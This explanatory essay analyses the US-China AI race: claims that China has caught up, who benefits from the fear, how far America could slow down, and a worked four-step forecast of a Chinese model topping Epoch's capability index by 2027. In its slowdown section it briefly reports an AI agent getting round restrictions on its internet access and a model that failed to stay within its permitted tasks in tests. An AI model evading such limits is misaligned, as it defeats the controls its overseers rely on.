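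Chinese manufacturing also worries people who were unimpressed by Chinese chatbots. In *China notes, July ’23* (2023), Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese industry, saw no Chinese answer to the new American models but still urged vigilance. He doubted that skill in AI would help the United States much if trade with China broke down.

Ding (2023) agrees that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, but he draws the opposite conclusion about China. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, he told a Senate committee that a country's capacity to spread new technology is crucial to judging its strength, and that by this standard China was "far from being a science and technology superpower". China Leadership Monitor likewise says that analysts who focus on Chinese research overestimate the challenge to the United States.

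Both sides could be partly right, because a country can have excellent automated ports and still have millions of small companies that barely use software. Ding's testimony came before the AI Plus initiative, but the initiative's targets don't show how much adoption has actually happened. A fair comparison would need data on what share of ordinary companies in each country use AI regularly and how much it improves their output.

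### Repeated claims that the gap has closed

The simplest argument against alarm is that people have said many times that China had caught up, and it has remained behind. In 2021 Forbes praised WuDao 2.0, a Beijing model with ten times as many parameters as GPT-3. Toner, Xiao and Ding later pointed out that the parameter count combined several models and was a poor guide to quality. In May 2026 the Washington Examiner said in *The US-China AI war heats up* that China had "closed the gap". That same month, CAISI put DeepSeek's best model eight months behind.

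In 2024 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern suggested some tests, including where the next result that everybody rushed to imitate would come from and whether people would prefer a Chinese model for their hardest tasks 18 months later. R1 counted in China's favor on the first test, but American models still do better on the second.

But the danger can grow even if the lag stays the same. A Chinese model six months behind the frontier in 2026 can do far more than one six months behind in 2023 could. The record is good reason to doubt the next claim that China has caught up, but it doesn't show that Chinese models are harmless.

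Qian says such claims persist because observers mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole country. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it. She makes similar objections about talent and data.

A forecast by Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, shows the problem with treating ambitions as achievements. Herman wrote that China's spending on generative AI would reach 33% of the world's AI investment by 2027. In 2025, Chinese generative AI companies received less than 1% as much private investment as American ones. The forecast now looks very unlikely to come true, although private investment isn't the same as total spending.

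Qian's argument covers only what China could exploit while the United States slowed down, so it doesn't rule out China benefiting more from its electricity supply and engineers in the 2030s.

### Whether the two countries want the same thing

Chan describes Chinese policymakers as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI seriously but aren't set on building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly any mental task a person can. If China isn't trying to reach AGI first, the United States has less reason to fear losing that race. Transformer adds that the AI Plus plan never mentions AGI, and that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as a state-led attempt would require.

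This is good evidence about the government but weaker evidence about private companies, which don't need a national AGI plan to build a leading model. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In *Trump on superintelligence*, Jacques Thibodeau (2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He thinks Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

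The Chinese government could also gain an advantage by backing several approaches to AI. CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* warns that China is funding other routes to general AI alongside language models, while Western companies have bet heavily on language models. If those models stopped improving, Western developers might struggle to change direction. For now, language models are improving quickly in both countries.

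### Who benefits from fear of China

Technology companies have often used fear of China to oppose regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for the Trump administration's AI plan, including in its request for looser copyright rules. Transformer also cites a report that Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

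The argument has succeeded in Washington. According to Lawfare, the idea of a race is central to the administration's deregulation. In July 2026 David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, used a CAISI report on Chinese progress to argue again for minimal rules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *An open letter to David Sacks* that too much American regulation wasn't the reason China was catching up. China caught up under stricter AI rules than America's, although those rules mostly govern content and wouldn't necessarily slow research.

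A warning can still be true if the person giving it profits from it. Companies also use the same fear to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic argues for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Critics have interests too. The Transformer article discloses that the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Chinese engineers noticed the pattern early. One complained in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* that the heads of several competing American companies were all calling for restrictions on China.

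### How far the United States could slow down

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should deliberately slow down, but only within limits. If democracies give up more time than their lead over China, he wrote, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will pull ahead. His conclusion depends on how fast Chinese developers would continue:

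months until the lead is gone = lead in months ÷ (Chinese speed − American speed)

Suppose American laboratories lead by six months of progress at the normal rate, then slow to half that rate. If Chinese developers continue at the normal rate, the lead lasts 6 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 12 months. If they slow to 80% of it because they have less to copy, the lead lasts 6 ÷ (0.8 − 0.5) = 20 months.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to expect Chinese AI to slow somewhat too. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American developers. Limits on American computing power or on AI-run research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. In the simple model of the lag, halving American training compute would shorten the lead by about three months. Holding finished models back for longer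 might even preserve the gap, because Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But laboratories would still build more powerful systems in private, so a release delay wouldn't slow AI development.

American laboratories have already slowed down several times:

- **August:** OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
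- **September:** OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in tests, according to Reuters.

These pauses followed safety problems rather than a decision that the lead was large enough. Altman has since said slowing down did real competitive harm, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. If it did, the harm isn't visible yet. The American lead on the Artificial Analysis index was larger in late November than in September, though the index had changed and the pauses may affect later models more.

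Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the United States to slow down comfortably, and nobody had a clear answer. If the answer is always "larger", she argues, getting ahead first becomes a permanent excuse not to regulate. Policymakers could instead start by deciding how long they want to slow down. Two years at half speed would use up 12 months of lead if China didn't slow down at all, and less if it did. Anthropic's target of a 12- to 24-month lead might be reasonable for such a plan, but without a plan it is hard to say why a six-month lead is too small.

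The United States would need a smaller lead if China slowed down too. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls the idea that China would race ahead "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Recent Chinese statements are less encouraging. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that any limits should target systems that could exceed their design or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace, and he wanted incident reporting to be mandatory.

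Yet Chinese authorities take the danger seriously. According to Thibodeau, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned in November that AI could threaten human survival if its capabilities suddenly took off, though it didn't call for slowing down. A few days later President Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither the agreement nor the plans commit either country to developing AI more slowly.

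American alarm may make such a commitment harder to reach. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes Chinese experts who see both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. Amodei's wish to keep the lead as large as possible makes that view easier to believe. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said the opening line of the American AI Action Plan, which declares a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

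## How to forecast which country will lead

A Chinese developer's model has roughly a 5% chance of holding the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at some point before the end of 2027. This is lower than the 17% to 28% that past records alone would suggest, because the top score rose so quickly in the autumn of 2026. To take the lead, a Chinese developer would probably need American companies to stop releasing better models for most of a year.

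This estimate takes four steps: settling the exact wording of the question, finding a base rate, adjusting it for present conditions, and updating it as events happen. The same steps work for other questions about the contest.

### Step one: the wording

Nobody can score a forecast that "China will take the lead in AI", because two people can look at the same models and disagree about whether it came true. A usable question specifies the index used to compare models, its version, what counts as a public release, how to assign a model to a country, and the closing date.

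The version matters because Epoch AI revises its scores. In November 2026 it adopted a new statistical method that gives better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). Scores for models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A one-point change can affect which model ranks first. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in June, ProPakistani reported its score as 161, against 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

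An earlier revision changed the record holder from Google to OpenAI. In Epoch AI's data from the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. By September 2026, Epoch AI had GPT-5.2 Pro two points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. The question should therefore use the scores that Epoch AI shows at the time and ignore later revisions.

The new method also has a weakness that could affect close contests. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points to benchmarks on which a model scores 100%. In formulas of this kind, capability depends on the logarithm of the odds of success, which is infinite at 100%, so the analyst has to replace 100% with a slightly lower score. The logarithm is 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, so the choice of replacement can change the estimate. This choice will matter more as models get perfect scores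 on more tests.

"Public release" is just as ambiguous. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in October, and it topped the Artificial Analysis index, but the newsletter writer Zvi complained in *AI #192* that nobody could use it yet. Epoch lists two dates for OpenAI's o3, its announcement on 20 December 2024 and its release on 16 April 2025. The choice between them can change a lag by nearly four months.

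Most models can be assigned to the country where the developer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters on release day. This rule doesn't settle which country gets credit when one company builds on another's weights. For example, Microsoft apparently based its Decision-1 model on a small Qwen model from Alibaba, according to Zvi's *AI #190*. Crediting the model to whoever releases it is simple, but a Chinese company could then take the record with an improved copy of an American model.

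A precise version of the question would be:

*Before 1 January 2028, will Epoch AI's ECI list show a publicly available model from a company with its ultimate headquarters in China scoring higher than every publicly available model from elsewhere? The central estimate shown at the time counts. A tie does not. A model built on another company's weights belongs to the company that releases it.*

The rule on ties already matters because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched the record in November, as Zvi reported in *AI #195*. The question asks about any time before the deadline, so a single day in first place would be enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record for only 16 days in 2025.

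### Step two: the base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. In this case, American companies have set all 20 overall records, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI's September table marks 23 models as record-setters, but it lists reasoning models and other models separately, and five of the other models came out when a reasoning model already had a higher score. Excluding those five leaves 18 overall records, the last set by Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have since set two more. Claude Fable 5.1 may also have held the record for two days in September.

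It would be rash to conclude that the chance of a Chinese record is zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count:

chance of success next time = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

For the next record this gives 1/22, or 4.5%. There will be several records before the deadline, however. The chance that the next one is American is 21/22. If it is, the chance that the one after it is American too is 22/23, and so on. Multiplying these fractions cancels most of the terms, so after n American records in a row the chance of at least one Chinese record among the next m is:

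m ÷ (n + m + 1)

American companies set seven records in the 12 months to early December 2026. At that pace there will be about eight more by the end of 2027, which gives 8/29, or 28%.

Counting by year gives a lower figure. No Chinese model set a record in 2023, 2024, 2025 or, so far, 2026, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/6 chance, or 17%, that one will in the next year.

About half of the difference between 28% and 17% comes from the recent pace of records. If records arrived at their average rate since GPT-4, there would be about six in 13 months, and the first method would give 6/27, or 22%. Most of the rest comes from the imaginary cases. Before any data, Laplace's rule makes a Chinese record as likely as not on each trial. This gives China a 50% chance of a record in the first year if each trial is a year, but an 89% chance of at least one among the first eight records if each trial is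 a record. The 20 American records don't completely outweigh that higher starting chance.

The starting assumption, or prior, matters a lot when there are only four years of data:

| Imaginary years added to the four real ones | Chance of a Chinese record in the next year |
|---|---|
| One with a Chinese record, one without (Laplace) | 1 ÷ 6 = 17% |
| Half a year with, half a year without | 0.5 ÷ 5 = 10% |
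| 0.2 with, 1.8 without (starting from a 10% chance) | 0.2 ÷ 6 = 3% |

Records aren't independent trials either. OpenAI set four in a row between December 2025 and April 2026 with closely related models, which is better evidence of one company's lead than of four separate wins. An alternative is to count each unbroken spell by one company at the top. There have been 12 since GPT-4, four of which began in the past 12 months. On this count, the chance that a Chinese company has the next spell is 1/14, or 7%, and the chance that one has any of the next four is 4/17, or 24%. Allowing for related models raises the estimate for the next change considerably but has little effect on the estimate for 2027.

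None of these counts measures how far the second-place country was behind. In Epoch AI's September data, a Qwen3 model that Alibaba released in July 2025 came closer to the record on its release date than any other Chinese model, falling 2.7 points short. GPT-5 raised the record 13 days later.

### Step three: present conditions

The gap to the record is now much larger. Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That is at the top of the range of 164.5 to 174.1 that Epoch AI's trend had implied for mid-November.

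In the year to July 2026, the best Chinese score rose by about 13 points to 157.3, scored by Kimi K3. If it keeps rising at that rate, it will reach about 176 by the end of 2027. The table compares this with three possible American paths that start from Fable 5.2's score.

| American progress after 9 November 2026 | American record at the end of 2027 | Best Chinese score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
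| 14 points a year, as since 2024 | 190 | 176 | China 14 points short |
| Seven points a year | 182 | 176 | China six points short |
| None | 174 | 176 | China passes the record around late October |

Fable 5.2 may have been an unusually large jump that the next models won't repeat. If the record returns to Epoch's trend line, it will be about 184 at the end of 2027, and Chinese models will fall short of it by eight points instead of 14.

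American progress could also speed up. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated how much Anthropic's models help the company develop new ones. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. This is stronger evidence of a feedback loop than anything available in the spring, although it covers one company and includes models the public can't use.

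The next step is to estimate the chance of a Chinese record under different conditions and weight each estimate by how likely those conditions are. The figures below are judgements. A year that fits more than one row counts only in the lowest of them.

| Conditions during 2027 | Chance of these conditions | Chance of a Chinese record under them | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight enforcement of the chip rules | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
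| Loose enforcement | 35% | 5% | 1.8% |
| A long American slowdown | 12% | 12% | 1.4% |
| Theft or publication of a leading American model | 3% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Total | 100% | | About 5% |

**Tight enforcement** means the US government refuses most licences for rented computing power and reduces smuggling. To set a record, a Chinese developer would then need a major discovery in efficiency or much better results from domestic chips than anyone has shown so far.

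**Loose enforcement** would let Moonshot and Alibaba keep most of their overseas capacity, which would shorten their lag. But in the simple model, halving the American compute advantage shortens the lag by only about three months, and the 14-point shortfall represents about a year of American progress.

**An American slowdown** would have to be long and nearly complete for China to take the lead. The table of scores shows that American companies would stay ahead even at half speed. If a freeze on releases began after another American record, Chinese developers would also have a higher score to beat and less time to beat it. Chinese progress would probably slow too. Still, Zvi reports in *AI #197* that American companies have paused training several times this year, and that Dario Amodei has published a second essay on pacing with proposals for legislation.

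**Theft** is plausible because the laboratories' security is imperfect. In October Zvi reported that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug. Later that month he wrote that red teamers, who test security by attacking it, had got into Anthropic's Slack. Neither incident is evidence that anyone has stolen a leading model. An unmodified copy would only tie with the original, so to take the lead a Chinese company would have to improve it and release it publicly, where people might recognise it. If an American company published the weights of a leading model, a Chinese company could improve and release that model openly.

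Chip policy doesn't change the total much. If the first two rows were replaced with a certainty of tight enforcement, the total would be about 4%, and with a certainty of loose enforcement it would be about 6%. Chip policy could easily change China's lag by several months, but China has to eliminate that lag to set a record.

A forecaster who lowers the yearly base rate of 17% to 5% is assuming that a gap as large as the present one is almost four times as likely if China won't take the record as if it will, because the odds fall from 1:5 to 1:19. That seems reasonable, given that no Chinese model has ever come within 2.7 points. Estimates between 2% and 10% are defensible.

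### How insiders' estimates compare

Justin Lin of Alibaba put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders in the next three to five years at "below 20 percent", and said 20% was "already very optimistic", Liu reported in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. Lin gave the estimate at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Z.ai hosted in Beijing on 10 January 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*.

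To compare this with a forecast for 2027, suppose the chance is the same every month and comes to 20% over four years. For the 13 months to the end of 2027, it is then:

1 − 0.8^(13 ÷ 48) ≈ 6%

The result is 8% with a three-year period and 5% with a five-year period. Both are upper limits, because Lin said "below". The figure for 2027 should be even lower if he expected Chinese companies to need time to catch up.

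Lin's estimate is close to the 5% above but not fully independent of it, because the executives at the summit pointed to the same shortage of computing power. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported their view that American infrastructure was 10 to 100 times as large. It is also unclear what counts as overtaking. Business Today (2026) described Lin's estimate as the odds of leapfrogging the leaders "through fundamental breakthroughs", which is harder than holding first place on one index for a day.

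Surveys and prediction markets need the same kind of conversion. A survey about which country will lead in 2030 may not define "lead", and a market bet on which company will top a chatbot ranking next month uses a different index and covers a much shorter period.

Market prices also tend to be too high for unlikely events with distant deadlines. Suppose traders could bet against a Chinese record by buying a contract for 95 cents that pays a dollar at the end of 2027 if they win. Their profit would be 5.3% over 13 months. If they could earn about that much on a safe deposit, few would make the bet, even if they thought the chance of a record was only 1%. A market price of 5% would therefore be weak evidence against an estimate of 2%.

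### Step four: signs to watch

A forecaster should decide in advance which events would change the estimate, because it is easy to explain away an awkward result afterwards.

| Date | Event | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2027 | Z.ai's GLM-5.5 | Release with a score near the record | A further delay |
| From 17 February 2027 | Decisions on licences for existing overseas data centres | Approval for large Chinese customers | Refusals, or operators dropping those customers |
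| January to mid-2027 | Moonshot's Kimi K4 | Release in early 2027, within about five points of the record | Release after June, or a small gain over K3 |
| During 2027 | A leading model trained wholly on Chinese chips | Outside tests that put it near the frontier | Failed runs or a return to Nvidia chips |
| Any time | An American pause | No new American record for six months or more | New records every two months, as in 2026 |

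Licensing will start in February and continue after that, because officials will review requests one by one. The number of approvals will matter less than who receives them. Ten small approvals could provide less computing power than one for a data centre that Moonshot or Alibaba uses.

Kimi K4 will be the most informative release. Kimi K3 scored 16.8 points more than the original Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. If K4 improves on K3 by the same amount, it will score about 174, level with the American record of November 2026. That would be a strong result for a company that may lose its overseas computing power, but the American record will probably be higher by then.

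For each sign, the forecaster can estimate how much more likely it is if China will take the record than if it won't. Suppose Kimi K4 comes within five points of the record. This might have a 40% chance of happening in futures where a Chinese model takes the record by the end of 2027, and a 5% chance in all other futures. Starting from 5%, the new estimate is:

(0.05 × 0.40) ÷ (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 30%

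If K4 doesn't come that close, the same method gives about 3%. Coming that close would change the estimate far more because it would be much more surprising.

Chips will take longer to judge. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Chan said "the real benchmark" would be models fully trained on domestic chips. DeepSeek V5 may be the first serious candidate, but only if DeepSeek also pretrained it on Huawei's chips.

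Outsiders may also learn more about unreleased American models. According to Zvi, OpenAI has begun to share the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. If it kept falling during a pause in releases, the American record would probably jump when the pause ended.

The estimate should also fall with each month that passes without a Chinese record, because less time remains for one. It should fall slowly at first, because China is more likely to take the record late in 2027 than early.

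### How earlier forecasts have done

In mid-2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that since DeepSeek's rise the United States had been "only maybe three to six months ahead" in models, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. His range was about right. In Epoch AI's September data, under the one-point rule, China's lag on 15 July 2025 was 3.5 months if we count from the American models' release, or 6.8 months if we count o3 from its announcement.

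He also said that Nvidia was about two years ahead of Huawei. That estimate looks too low for training chips, since Huawei's newest one is still slower than Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

In the same article, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said China "could absolutely catch up if the United States falls off its game". He may be right, but nobody can score the claim because it has no date and no test for whether the United States has fallen off its game. Tom's Hardware's forecast that the lag could grow to nine months has a similar problem because it gives no deadline.

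Elon Musk's prediction that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027 is easier to check. Claude Fable 5, the current version when he made the prediction, scored 162.5 on the ECI. In July, Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind, a gap that Chinese models would close in about five months at their recent rate of progress. Musk's forecast therefore looks likely to come true, but even then China would be well short of the record.

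*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, has had mixed results on the speed of progress, but these results don't show which country will lead. Zvi says METR's findings put AI-run research several months ahead of the scenario. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the scenario greatly overestimates what AI can do in real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October, when the length of research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the scenario predicted. Both could be right, because AI could speed up a company's research a lot while still failing at long, messy projects.

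A simple way to score forecasts that come with a probability is the Brier score:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If no Chinese model takes the record, a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 and one of 20% scores 0.04. If one does, they score 0.90 and 0.64. One question isn't enough to tell who forecasts better, so it helps to ask several with nearer deadlines, such as whether Z.ai will release GLM-5.5 before April 2027.

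### Common mistakes

Many poor forecasts start from one impressive release. When Kimi K3 came out, an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) said it had taken the American technology industry by surprise and "appears to be catching up". A week later Bloomberg Intelligence reported a record-low gap of 6%. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, one of its analysts said that Kimi showed Z.ai's success was "not a one-off". But two good releases in two months don't make a trend, as the ECI shows:

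| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese score | Record | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | 146.5 | 155.1 | 8.6 |
| 15 July | 153.6 | 162.5 | 8.9 |
| 16 July (Kimi K3) | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 September (GPT-6 Astra) | 157.3 | 169 | About 12 |
| 9 November (Claude Fable 5.2) | 157.3 (Kimi K3) | 174 | About 17 |

Kimi K3 cut the gap between American and Chinese models by more than a third in a day, and seven weeks later GPT-6 Astra made the gap wider than it had been before Kimi K3. Measuring the gap on fixed dates, such as the first of every month, would prevent a forecaster from choosing the day after a launch that favors one country.

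The last row contains a different mistake. It compares an American model from November with a Chinese one from July, although Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 by the end of October and Alibaba released Qwen4 Max in November, so the real gap is probably smaller than 17 points. Companies make the same mistake in their own favour when they compare a new model with a rival's old one. A fair comparison uses the best model available from each country on the same day.

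People also treat plans as results, which Qian identifies as a common source of exaggerated claims about China. DeepSeek plans to train V5 on a cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips, but it can't use the cluster until Huawei delivers the chips. American plans are uncertain too. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, so a forecaster who had counted on that release in the summer would have been wrong.
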